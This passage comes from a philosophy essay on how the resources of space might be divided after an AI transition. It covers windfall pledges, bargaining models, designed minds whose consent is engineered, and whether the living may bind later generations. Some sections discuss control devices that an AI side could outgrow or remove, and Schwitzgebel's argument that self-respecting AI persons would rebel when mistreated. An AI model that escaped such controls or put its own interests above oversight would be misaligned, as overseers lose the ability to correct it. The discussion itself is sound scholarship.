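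*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies pledge a share of any extremely large profits before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company with annual profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

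The promise costs little when a company makes it, because the company will probably never have to pay. If it had a 1% chance of earning those profits by 2060 and then owed the same amount every year forever, the expected cost in today's terms would be about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

A self-interested contender has less reason to include people who could never have won. She gains by insuring herself against losing to a rival, but a retired teacher cannot offer her any insurance. O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit humanity broadly, and hope this will reduce inequality and the risk of political upheaval. A pledge to divide the prize only among the companies in the race could also make the race safer. So uncertainty about the winner explains why contenders would share with one another, but they would need to care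 about everyone else, or face some leverage from them, to include them too.

### What people can still withhold

Ordinary people have some leverage at present. Bostrom lists several ways they can influence AI companies, including voting, protesting, and refusing to work for them or buy from them. Other governments can bar a company from their markets or seize data centres on their territory.

Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Shareholders would get a vote and part of the profits. The proposal appeals to self-interest on both sides. A rival state that owns shares has less reason to race recklessly or sabotage the project, and the company gains influential supporters who will resist any attempt to seize it.

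Shareholding would give many people little say. The richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth, and people in poor countries would each have very little influence. Bostrom answers that the realistic alternatives are worse. If the US government took over AGI development, 95.8% of the world's population would own none of it. He puts the Gini coefficient, which is 1 when one person owns everything, at about 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and about 0.96 for a nationalised American project, even if every American had an equal stake.

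A different proposal counts every living person without requiring anyone to buy in. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested building an extremely advanced AI to do what people would want if they were wiser. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would act on what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, to whatever extent most of them would then agree.

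One of Yudkowsky's reasons was strategic. According to Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), one section of Yudkowsky's essay recommends that designers avoid giving living people a motive to fight over the AI's starting rules. Hibbard objected that this ignores the politics of AI design. But a mutual-advantage theorist can accept Yudkowsky's reason. If the designers leave a group out, its members have something to fight for, and the fight could leave the designers worse off than including them would.

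The strategic argument for including people covers only those who could fight. It doesn't obviously apply to a subsistence farmer with no vote and no weapons, unless others would fight on her behalf. "Everyone alive" may still be the easiest line to agree on, because people would argue about where to draw any narrower one. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for a selected group instead, though it accepts that a large group is safer than an individual, who might be a psychopath. Choosing a few thousand people at random would already make that risk small. Future beings can't fight at all, so the strategic argument gives nobody a reason to include them.

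### What a ban on coercion would add

Gauthier's proviso, which forbids gaining by making others worse off, would protect the farmer even though she cannot fight. In the example with s at 10, it rules out the 3.8% offer and requires that everyone else get at least 10%.

Changing the rule for dividing the gains would help much less. Mohseni repeated his calculations with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives the same division as Gauthier's rule when there are two parties. In cases where θ was above 0.8, humans needed a median α of 0.963, compared with 0.973 under Nash's solution.

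The proviso also removes some of weaker people's leverage. If workers threaten to wreck data centres unless they get a galaxy, they too are trying to gain by making others worse off. The proviso lets them refuse to work, but once θ reaches 1, others lose nothing if they do. It would then guarantee them only their no-interaction baseline, which for almost everyone includes nothing beyond the Earth.

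People without bargaining power might be able to claim more because of how the owners gained their position. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that humanity at large will have borne the risks of developing AI. If a company exposed everyone to a chance of disaster for its own gain, it arguably made them worse off, and the proviso would require it to compensate them. Every living person would have this claim, whether or not they have any power. But compensation for a risk could be far less than an equal share of the galaxies, and a company that needs nobody's cooperation has little reason to respect the proviso.

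### Who is negotiating now

Few of these people are represented in the current negotiations. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

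As reported, neither arrangement covers who owns resources in space. But the participants have the kinds of leverage Mohseni describes. Most of the companies develop advanced AI, Nvidia designs chips that much of the industry depends on, and the two governments could seriously harm each other. American voters have some influence through their government, but a farmer in Malawi has no obvious influence on either set of talks.

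### Keeping the agreement once leverage has gone

An early agreement to include everyone would achieve little if the winner could ignore it later. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw from a Windfall Clause after learning how capable their rivals are. But those firms are still racing, and they gain from the pledge because it makes the race safer. A firm that has already won without a disaster no longer needs that safety. In the earlier example, the prize is then worth 0.9 to the winner if it keeps the pledge and 1 if it doesn't. Bova and colleagues also note that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

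O'Keefe and colleagues admit that careful drafting probably cannot stop a company that decides to break its legal commitments. Gauthier's constrained maximisation cannot stop such a company either, because it allows a party to leave an agreement once that party would do better alone.

Mohseni shows that this problem can hurt both sides even before the balance of power changes. If everyone else can still halt the development of more capable AI, they will do so when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. The halt may be wasteful, because some later division would have been better for both sides. The AI side would like to promise that division, but everyone else knows the AI side will have no reason to keep its promise once it is stronger.

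In one numerical example, Mohseni varies how independent and how powerful the AI side later becomes. If the AI side doesn't care about others at all, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the combinations. If its care for others (α) is 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because an AI side with moderate care offers such good terms at first that people prefer to stop there. Wasteful halts disappear once α reaches 0.998.

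Both sides could therefore gain from a device that makes the promise binding, and Mohseni argues that people should build it while they still have leverage. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to the data centres, which would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. No single country could shut the data centres down, but two thirds of the countries acting together could. Trammell and Ho consider giving each citizen some machines and a switch to turn them off, so that citizens could withhold their machines as workers now withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho warn that installing such switches in critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous if done badly.

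Devices like these fit the logic of mutual advantage well because they replace the leverage that people had as workers. But they have to keep working against an opponent that may become much cleverer than their designers, and they protect people only while the relevant machines are within reach. A company might obey the key-holders until it had launched its probes. A signal from Earth takes more than two million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and by then the probes' descendants could have removed the switch.

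A law could bind the winner for longer if something powerful enough enforced it. But Mohseni points out that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself. People who wanted a promise about distant galaxies to be kept would probably have to build it into the minds that settle those galaxies.

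## Checking whether created minds were designed to agree

People who can design the minds that settle distant galaxies to keep a promise can also design them to want very little. If those minds then accept a small share, their agreement is engineered consent, meaning that it comes from preferences the other party designed to produce it. This is a special problem for mutual-advantage contractarianism, which takes the parties' preferences as given and bases the terms on what people with those preferences would agree to. Gauthier required preferences to be "considered", meaning stable under experience and reflection. But a designed preference can also be stable, so a party that designs another's preferences can still determine most of the agreement.

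These preferences are unlikely to arise by chance. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that artificial persons, if they ever exist, will most likely result from deliberate choices about architecture and training.

### A mind that one unit satisfies

Suppose someone creates a digital mind, and the two of them can produce 100 units together but nothing apart, so both baselines are zero. If the mind values every unit, each side can claim all 100. Minimax relative concession then gives them 50 each, so each gives up half of its possible gain.

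Now suppose the maker builds the mind so that one unit satisfies it completely. The maker can still claim 100, but the mind can claim only 1. If the mind gets y units, the two concessions are equal when:

(1 − y) / 1 = y / 100

The mind gets about 0.99 units and the maker about 99.01. Each gives up just under 1% of its possible gain, so by the rule's measure this agreement is far better than the equal split. More generally, if the maker designs a mind that needs k units to be satisfied (up to 100), the mind gets 100k / (100 + k).

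| Units that satisfy the mind | Mind's share | Maker's share | Concession by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.09 | 90.91 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99.01 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 99.90 | 0.1% |

Nash's solution would hardly help, because it would give the mind its whole unit and leave the maker with 99. Gauthier's rule also gave B less when she had no use for more than 40 units, but nobody had chosen her wants in order to profit from them.

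Gauthier's proviso doesn't help either. Without its maker the mind would not exist, so he has not made it worse off.

A maker who faces a rival could gain by designing a greedy mind instead. Suppose the maker, the rival and the mind must all work together to produce the 100 units. If all three want as much as they can get, each receives a third. But if the mind is also devoted to its maker and hands over its share, the maker ends up with two thirds. A rival who expected this would have some self-interested reason to find out how the mind came by its values before accepting it as a separate party.

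If someone objected that living people had left nothing for later beings, the living could also silence that complaint by designing future digital minds to be content with nothing.

### Petersen's defence of willing servants

It is hard to explain how the maker has cheated the one-unit mind, since the mind gets 99% of what it wants. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defended a practice that raises the same puzzle. He imagined intelligent robots designed to want to do tasks people find unpleasant, such as laundry. He agreed that slavery is wrong, but held that these robots would not be slaves because they would not be working against their will. His defense did not extend to changing the desires of a person who already exists, which he thought clearly wrong. He also required that the robots be able to give up their tasks or walk off.

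Petersen answers a Kantian critic with a dilemma. If the robot can act autonomously, it is pursuing an end of its own when it does the laundry, and we respect its autonomy by letting it. If it can't, we wrong it no more than we wrong a washing machine.

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen later described a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can make a person with almost any hardwired desires. Suppose natural selection eventually produces humans who like nothing more than making other people happy. Few would call them unfree, or think it wrong to give birth to one. But the Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of such a person today. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't, then a person's freedom depends on how they came into existence, even when everything else about them is the same. Petersen finds this hard to believe. He also thinks that if people designed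 to love doing laundry had none left to do, we would owe them a supply of unnecessarily dirty clothes.

Petersen also doubts that pressing the button wrongs anyone, because of the non-identity problem: a different button would have produced a different person. He accepts that it may be worse to create a less fulfilling life *instead of* a more fulfilling one, even if nobody in particular suffers, but he sees nothing wrong with creating it *in addition to* the more fulfilling one. Otherwise, he points out, we would have to think the world gets a little worse whenever a dolphin is born.

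The distinction between adding and replacing makes his defence harder to apply to the cosmic endowment. The maker of the one-unit mind adds a contented being to the world, but he also keeps about 49 units that would have gone to a mind with larger wants if he had made one instead.

Petersen sometimes still feels that something is wrong with pushing the buttons, but he gives this feeling little weight because such feelings have a terrible record with beings who differ from us. He also warns that people who stand to gain from robot servants will be strongly tempted to rationalise, and he recommends a wide margin for error.

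### Self-respect and modest wants

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, discuss a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it. The cow is supposed to have capacities much like a human's, which makes it the diners' equal, yet it treats its life as less important than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that the cow lacks self-respect, and they blame its creators. They propose that designers should give any AI that deserves human-level moral consideration an appropriate sense of its own value.

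They have a similar objection to Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who wants whatever his owner wants. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must too. He can't think for himself about what is worth wanting.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues more controversially that nobody should build AI persons that always yield to human interests, unless humanity's survival depended on it. His reason is that a person with self-respect will sometimes put their own interests before other people's, and will rebel if treated badly enough. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and one of his suggestions is to build only AI systems that are not persons.

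But Schwitzgebel does not think wanting little shows a lack of self-respect. He describes Cam, a sixty-year-old custodian who graduated from his university in the 1980s and has worked in its cafeteria ever since. Cam has never sought promotion. He spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot could live like this and still respect itself, as long as it insisted on its turn with the library books and would quit if the job became intolerable.

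The one-unit mind could be like Cam. It might know that it is its maker's equal and insist on its one unit, but have no use for a second. Requiring self-respect would rule out the cow and the butler, but it might allow a design that gains the maker 49 units.

### The history of a desire

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) raises an objection that does apply to the one-unit mind. Bales considers AI servants that are about as sophisticated as humans, enjoy serving, could leave at any time and have never wanted anything else. He thinks creating them would impair their autonomy in two ways. The first is that they would have no independent desires. A servant would vacuum, for example, only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares such a servant with Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though she still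 has many independent desires.

The other objection concerns how the servants came to want it. According to Bales, whatever a person desires, their autonomy is impaired if they have those desires because the desires serve their creator's interests. The one-unit mind's wish for one unit isn't about its maker, but Bales's objection applies if the maker gave it that wish so that he could keep the rest.

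To show that history matters to autonomy, Bales uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is not, so the dean hypnotises her until her psychology matches Ann's in every relevant way. Even then, only Ann seems autonomous. Petersen could reply that the dean overrode desires Beth already had, whereas the person created by the Person-o-Matic had no earlier desires to override. Bales therefore needs an account of what makes an influence at the moment of creation illegitimate, and he considers two.

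On Mele's account, the creator compels a mind if he gives it desires that it is psychologically unable to shed. Humans have a few such desires, such as the desire for food, but also many that we can drop or that we develop later. On the account Bales prefers, an influence is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency, for instance by treating them as a tool. A person operating a Person-o-Matic can show this disrespect and natural selection can't, which would explain why the evolved person might be autonomous when the duplicate is not.

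Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others and partly on their past. Both assumptions are disputed, and someone who rejects both will probably side with Petersen. Bales also argues only that we have strong reasons against creating willing servants, which other considerations could outweigh.

Bales does have a good answer to the claim that nobody is wronged. A husband may act wrongly if he changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, even if she ends up no worse off. In an example by Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child purely to sell it into slavery. Bales agrees with Kavka that this is wrong, even if the child's life is better than no life at all.

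Schwitzgebel and Garza add that a mind needs time to reconsider its values. They compare two space probes. Sun Probe wakes in orbit already wanting to dive into the Sun to collect data, and three days later it dies there in ecstasy. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets people with different values and slowly decides on the same mission. The two may end up identical apart from their memories, but Second Probe had a chance to choose otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza think designers should give this chance to any AI that can reflect on its values as humans do.

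The maker could lose a great deal by allowing such a chance. After a few decades among people who want galaxies, the one-unit mind might want one too. But if the parties had already made a permanent division, changing its mind would not increase its share.

### One generation making the next

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas discussed parents who might choose their children's genes. A child can argue with her upbringing and reject it as an adult, but she can't argue with a genetic design that her parents settled before she could answer. Habermas feared that she might not regard herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of those who designed her, since she could never design them in return. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

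A digital mind might be able to edit desires that a human could not. This meets part of Habermas's objection, but only if the mind can do the editing itself, rather than just its maker. The relationship between maker and mind would still be one-way, which matters more in a bargain than in a family because a bargain is supposed to settle what each side owes the other.

C. S. Lewis worried that one generation might gain this advantage over all later ones. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Each generation normally limits its predecessors' power by rebelling against what they hand down. But if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, Lewis thought everyone born afterwards would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because that generation would already have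 decided how the machines would be used. He called those who held this power the Conditioners.

Lewis did not object to teaching values. Smilde, in *C. S. Lewis*, explains that *The Abolition of Man* begins with a school textbook according to which someone who calls a waterfall "sublime" is only describing their own feelings. Lewis thought that some value judgements reflect an objective moral order, which he called the Tao. A teacher who passes on the Tao is also bound by it, but the Conditioners follow only their own wishes.

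In *On the abolition of man* (2024), Carlsmith answers C. S. Lewis that creating someone with particular values need not take away their freedom. If you create Bob knowing what he will choose, you also create the motives and reasoning that make up his freedom, so the choices are still his. Lewis could not easily deny this, because as a Christian he believed that God had created people without making them slaves.

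Carlsmith's reply works well against the claim that every designed mind is a slave, but it gives much less support to the claim that a designed mind's agreement makes a division fair. If a buyer secretly picks the seller's negotiator, she may sign the contract freely, but her signature is weak evidence that the price was reasonable.

### Being glad afterwards

A maker could point out that the mind is glad to exist and to be as it is. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason to distrust this kind of contentment. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. He asked why justice should aim to satisfy wants that have shrunk to fit the available options.

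Elster also warned against assuming that rulers cause their subjects' resignation just because they benefit from it. There is no such doubt about the one-unit mind, since its maker chose k. One natural check for adaptive preferences is to lower the branch and see whether the fox still turns down the grapes. But this check fails for the one-unit mind, because if we offered it 50 units, it would sincerely refuse 49 of them.

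Elizabeth Harman argued in a 2009 paper that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason to do something even when the prediction is true. She considers parents who could give their deaf baby hearing. If they decide not to, the child may grow up to love her life, and the parents may be glad of their decision because they love the person she has become. Their gladness is reasonable, but it reflects attachment to the life she actually has. They would have been just as glad of the opposite choice, so their gladness can't show which choice was better.

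Schwitzgebel makes a similar point with a darker case. Two parents have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and then painlessly kill it at age nine, so they can spend their money on other things. The child might prefer this life to none, but the parents still act wrongly.

### Four tests

The maker's best reply is that he had to give the mind *some* preferences, because a mind without any could not act, let alone bargain. No set of preferences is neutral. For a digital mind, wanting every available star is no more natural than being content with one. Evolution gave humans many of their desires because those desires helped our ancestors reproduce, which is a poor reason to copy them. Modest minds could even make the world better, since 100 units of resources would satisfy 100 minds that each want one.

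Even Bales, one of the critics, rejects the view, which he attributes to Maciej Musiał, that choosing a mind's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. He suspects that creators can preserve autonomy if they choose a mind's goals for the sake of its flourishing and leave it plenty of freedom to decide how to flourish. Knowing that someone chose a mind's values therefore doesn't settle whether it is autonomous, and the literature suggests four better questions.

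One test is whether the mind could revise the value it was designed to hold. Petersen says that robots designed to love laundry could reason themselves out of it, as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating, but that this might be about as unlikely as people reasoning themselves out of food and sex. If none of them ever does this, the ability is weak evidence that they are free. Stronger evidence would be that some minds of the same design changed their values after years among people with other aims.

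**Would it endorse how it got the value?** A mind that would be horrified to learn its own history has a strong complaint. But a maker can also design a mind to approve of its history. Sun Probe, for example, knows exactly how its makers designed it and joyfully affirms every detail.

One check is whether the designer gained by choosing the mind's preferences. Because this check is about the designer, he can't pass it by giving the mind another preference. A gain is not conclusive, since parents also benefit from raising considerate children. The test is whether he would have chosen differently if he had nothing to gain. If he gives a mind modest wants and the resources this saves go to other minds, there is little to object to, but if he keeps them himself, the mind's consent should count for very little.

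**Can it refuse or leave?** Bales's servants can leave at any time but never want to, so the freedom to leave is most useful to a mind that can also revise its values. Leaving also requires somewhere to go, which for a digital mind means hardware that its maker can't switch off. In the 100-unit example, a mind that walked away would get nothing.

The third question matters most in a division of resources. One remedy is for the parties to fix a created mind's share before anyone designs its preferences. If the mind will own 50 units in any case, its maker gains nothing by making it content with one. The mind could keep the other 49 in case its preferences changed, or give them to anyone except the maker. The parties would also have to limit how many minds each could create, or the rule would reward people for producing many loyal minds.

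Rival makers might accept such a rule, because each would want to stop the others from multiplying their claims. A maker without rivals would have no self-interested reason to accept it, so the case for binding him has to rest on something other than mutual advantage. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015), for example, argues that we would probably owe more to the minds we create than to strangers.

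### What AI developers have done

AI developers already shape their models' apparent preferences, although people disagree about whether current models really want anything. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows a model to pursue only the goals that its instructions entail and forbids it to treat its own survival or the acquisition of resources as an end in itself. The safety reasons for this are clear, but if such a model were a person, its desires would be derivative in just the way that worries Bales.

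In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out the values it trains its Claude models to have and hopes Claude will come to regard as its own. The company asked Claude models for comments on the text and wants to hear where they disagree. It accepts that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. The second test has the same weakness, as Sun Probe shows.

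Anthropic has given its models a few ways to refuse or object. In August 2025 it let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but it didn't commit to acting on those preferences. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can't quit as a human employee could and doesn't get paid. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including retraining, while people still lack good ways to verify an AI's values.

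None of these measures deals with property. Suppose a later model told its developer, in an interview of this kind, that it wanted no share of the cosmic endowment. The developer would have trained the model and might own more because of its answer, so somebody with no stake in the outcome would need to examine how the training had produced that answer before anyone relied on it.

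## Asking what authority the living have over those who come later

Suppose all eight billion or so people alive at the AI transition freely agree to divide the cosmic endowment into equal shares, and all have equal bargaining power. They would still be deciding who owns everything within reach for as long as there is anything to own. If people eventually lived around one in a thousand of the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars, with eight billion at each, they would outnumber those who made the agreement by at least a hundred million to one. These later people would have had no say in it. They could not move away from the arrangement, because every place they could reach would already have an owner, and they could not undo it if its terms were permanent.

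The legitimacy objection is that the parties had no authority to divide cosmic resources on behalf of other people, however fairly they treated one another. Giving those people a generous share does not answer the objection, because it is about who made the decision. If a stranger sells your house for a good price and sends you the money, you can still object that he had no right to sell it.

The objection assumes that power over people needs a justification that those people could accept. Mutual-advantage contractarians reject this. But anyone who defends the division by saying that everyone alive agreed to it is treating agreement as a source of authority, so they have to explain why the agreement of later beings doesn't matter.

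### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked James Madison whether one generation has a right to bind another. His letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and keep what it yields but may not use it up. Jefferson argued that when a man dies, his land returns to society, and his heirs receive it only under society's rules. He has no natural right to leave it burdened with his debts. If he did, he could consume several generations' harvests in his lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

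The historian Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that this premise was common at the time. Jefferson turned it into a calculation. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt lasting 34 years, at 22 one lasting 33, and at 54 one lasting only a year.

Real people come of age and die every day, so Jefferson looked for the time it takes half the adults alive at any moment to die. He used a French table of 23,994 people's ages at death, and imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and die at the ages it lists. Half of those over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then most of those who made a law or contracted a debt are dead, so he concluded that every law, constitution and public debt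 expires after 19 years. He wrote that enforcing one for longer "is an act of force, and not of right".

One of Jefferson's examples is a loan from Genoa to the French under Louis XV. The borrowers pay nothing for 19 years, after which France owes 12⅝% a year forever. That is roughly the annual interest on a 5% loan if the unpaid interest compounded for 19 years. The borrowers spend the money on food and drink, and most of them are dead when payments begin. Jefferson thought their successors would owe nothing.

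He applied the principle to property too, including perpetual monopolies and land given to the church forever. A legislature could grant these only for its own time, so even people who later bought them in good faith had bought something the seller had no right to sell. On this view, someone who bought a galaxy from its first owner would get only what that owner had, a right to use it for a while.

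Jefferson's figure of 19 years would no longer work after the AI transition. His society has a constant size, so newcomers become the majority just as half the original adults have died. If the parties were digital minds that did not age, half of them might never die, so their laws might never expire, even if newcomers outnumbered them a million to one. If laws instead expired when newcomers became the majority, anyone who could copy digital minds could end those laws by producing a new majority in an afternoon. Jefferson's principle may still be sound, but it would need a different rule for when laws expire.

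### Madison's reply

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, answered in February 1790 that the idea was a great one but did not altogether fit the course of human affairs. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that age brings, encourage factions, and might leave the country without a government for a time. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as the date approached. The property problem is serious for space settlement, since nobody would rely on a 19-year title to launch a probe that takes ten thousand years to arrive.

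Madison also argued that nature gave the living the earth only in its natural state, and that those who benefit from earlier people's improvements owe something in return. He added that some debts are mainly for posterity's benefit, and he thought the young republic's own debt might be one of them. But the debts that earlier people leave to later people should not exceed what the earlier people advanced to them.

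By that standard the living could ask a good deal for the technology that makes other stars reachable, but they haven't improved a galaxy that nobody has visited. Claiming the whole galaxy in return for the probe would be like a ferryman claiming the island he rows people to. The claim would be stronger if later people could never build probes themselves, since the galaxy is worthless to anyone who can't reach it. But they could presumably work out how, so the living would mostly be saving them time.

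Madison's last argument was that majority rule, which Jefferson relied on, itself depends on consent. He thought a majority has no natural right to bind a minority and gets that right only from an earlier agreement, which in strict theory must be unanimous. Everyone who comes of age would therefore have to accept majority rule expressly, unless silence counts as acceptance. Madison concluded that silence must count, so people who don't object to established laws tacitly assent to them. Even so, he said he would be delighted if the United States adopted Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on the burdens each generation imposes on the next.

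### Governing beyond the grave

A year later Thomas Paine took up the question in public. Edmund Burke, attacking the French Revolution, had cited declarations in which the English Parliament of 1688 submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary forever. Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* that Parliament had authority only from the people then living, and he called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of all tyrannies. He added that English law did not let even parents control their children past 21.

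Paine thought that an old law stays in force because the living could repeal it and don't, and their failure to repeal it passes for consent. A law that forbids its own repeal rules out this kind of consent, so in his view it is void. Paine and Madison both accept silence as consent, but Paine requires that the people who stay silent could have changed the law. A division of resources that nobody can reverse fails this test, even if later beings like it.

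Jefferson was less willing than Paine to treat a failure to repeal a law as consent to it. He argued that an expiry date is better than a power of repeal, because the people cannot assemble themselves, factions capture their councils, and bribery corrupts their representatives. Bad laws can therefore outlast the support for them. Distance would make this problem much worse. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so settlers at its edges would need tens of thousands of years to collect one another's votes.

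In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume had already denied that an ancient agreement could still have authority, since this would mean that fathers can bind their children down to the most remote generations. He pointed out that even in 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. He also rejected the idea that people tacitly consent to a government by staying where they are, because a poor labourer who knows no foreign language cannot freely leave. Hume compared this to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea.

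Someone born on a planet whose star belongs to someone else would be in a similar position, except that every place within reach would also have an owner. Hume still thought governments had authority. He considered consent the best foundation for government but so rare that there had to be another, and he traced duties such as respecting property to the needs of society, which could not survive if people neglected them. A defender of the division could argue the same way, but she would have to show that later beings need these particular owners, when they may need only some settled rule about who owns what.

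### Making consent real

In *Libertarianism without inequality*, the political philosopher Michael Otsuka bases political authority on each person's free consent. He tries to defend tacit consent by changing the conditions in which people give it. *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* (Agmon, 2016) sets out Otsuka's conditions for counting residence as consent. Worldly resources must be distributed equally enough that everyone can afford to move, and there must be enough different societies to move to. A body above these societies must settle their borders and keep the distribution equal.

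These conditions would be very hard to meet on Earth. The cosmic endowment could make them much easier, because dissenters could take some unclaimed stars and found their own society. If the living had already divided everything, newcomers would have nowhere to go and no means to pay for the journey, unless the agreement gave each of them a share when they came into existence.

Agmon argues that Jefferson's own scheme can't secure everyone's consent either. People who reach voting age just after a vote must wait up to 19 years for the next one, and until then their elders govern them without their consent, as the dead did before. Outvoted citizens haven't consented either, unless they agreed to let the majority decide. Holding a vote every four years would shorten the wait but make the upheavals Madison feared more frequent. Otsuka is less worried about upheaval, since the parliaments of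 Britain and Israel can change their constitutions by simple majority but seldom make major changes.

Perhaps all this shows that consent theory is flawed. Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, raises this possibility about Otsuka's book, and the political theorist Jacob Levy, commenting on Bertram's essay, thinks that no actual state could pass the consent theorist's test. If so, either no state is legitimate or consent is the wrong test. An objection that applied equally to every inherited law, even traffic laws, would be little help in deciding how to divide cosmic resources.

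A weaker version avoids this problem by requiring only that people be able to change the rules they inherit, whether or not they consented to them. Jörg Tremmel concludes in *Whose Constitution?* (2019) that very rigid constitutions are incompatible with justice between generations. González-Ricoy, in *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* (2016), wants later generations to live under rules of their own choosing. He finds insurmountable problems with giving constitutions expiry dates, but thinks regular constitutional conventions could work if they are inclusive, deliberative and collectively authorised by the people. Most ordinary laws pass this test, but permanent ownership of everything within reach clearly fails it.

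### Power without an answer

Other philosophers describe the problem as one of domination. In the republican tradition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. In 2011 John Nolt argued that people who emit greenhouse gases dominate posterity in this sense. Patrick Taylor Smith has also treated the power of earlier generations over later ones as domination. If they are right, generosity from the living would not end the domination, just as a master's kindness does not free a slave. Later beings would need some check on what the living can do to them, and that check would have to operate before those beings exist.

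Ludvig Beckman doubts that one people can exercise legal power over a future people. Axel Gosseries similarly argues that the dead can't enforce their rules, so their laws bind the living only as long as living judges and police choose to apply them. But a chief executive who never meets the staff can still exercise power over them through a line manager. Likewise, judges who follow an old constitution may be carrying out the instructions of the people who wrote it. Beckman himself accepts that constitutions instruct later officials.

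On Earth, those officials can stop applying old law. If every American judge refused to apply the Constitution tomorrow, its framers could do nothing. The owners of galaxies could instead build machines to defend their titles forever. Later beings would then have no officials to persuade or replace. This arrangement may be too crude to count as law, but it is a much clearer case of domination than an old constitution is.

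Dennis Thompson argued in a 2010 paper that democracies favour the present because they respond to people who can vote now, which later citizens cannot do. A referendum of every living person on the cosmic endowment would be extremely democratic by ordinary standards, but it would still have this bias. Thompson proposed that the living act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens keep the ability to make decisions together. Such trustees would have to leave some decisions to later people, but they would not need to guess what those people will want in ten thousand years.

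### Deciding for people nobody can ask

A natural reply is that no one can consult later beings. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* makes this point about the view that nobody may take natural resources without everyone's consent. Getting consent from people who live at other times is strictly impossible, so the view would apparently forbid even the first farmer from fencing a field.

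The living have to make some decisions for the absent, just as a surgeon has to operate on an unconscious patient. But the surgeon may do only what can't wait, and may not use the operation to benefit himself. If states were about to fight over the nearest stars, an agreement to prevent the war could not wait, but it could be a truce with provisional claims and would not need to assign distant galaxies permanently. Some galaxies will recede out of reach while people deliberate, though, and even a truce binds people who never accepted it. The fact that treaties have often bound absent peoples does not make the practice legitimate.

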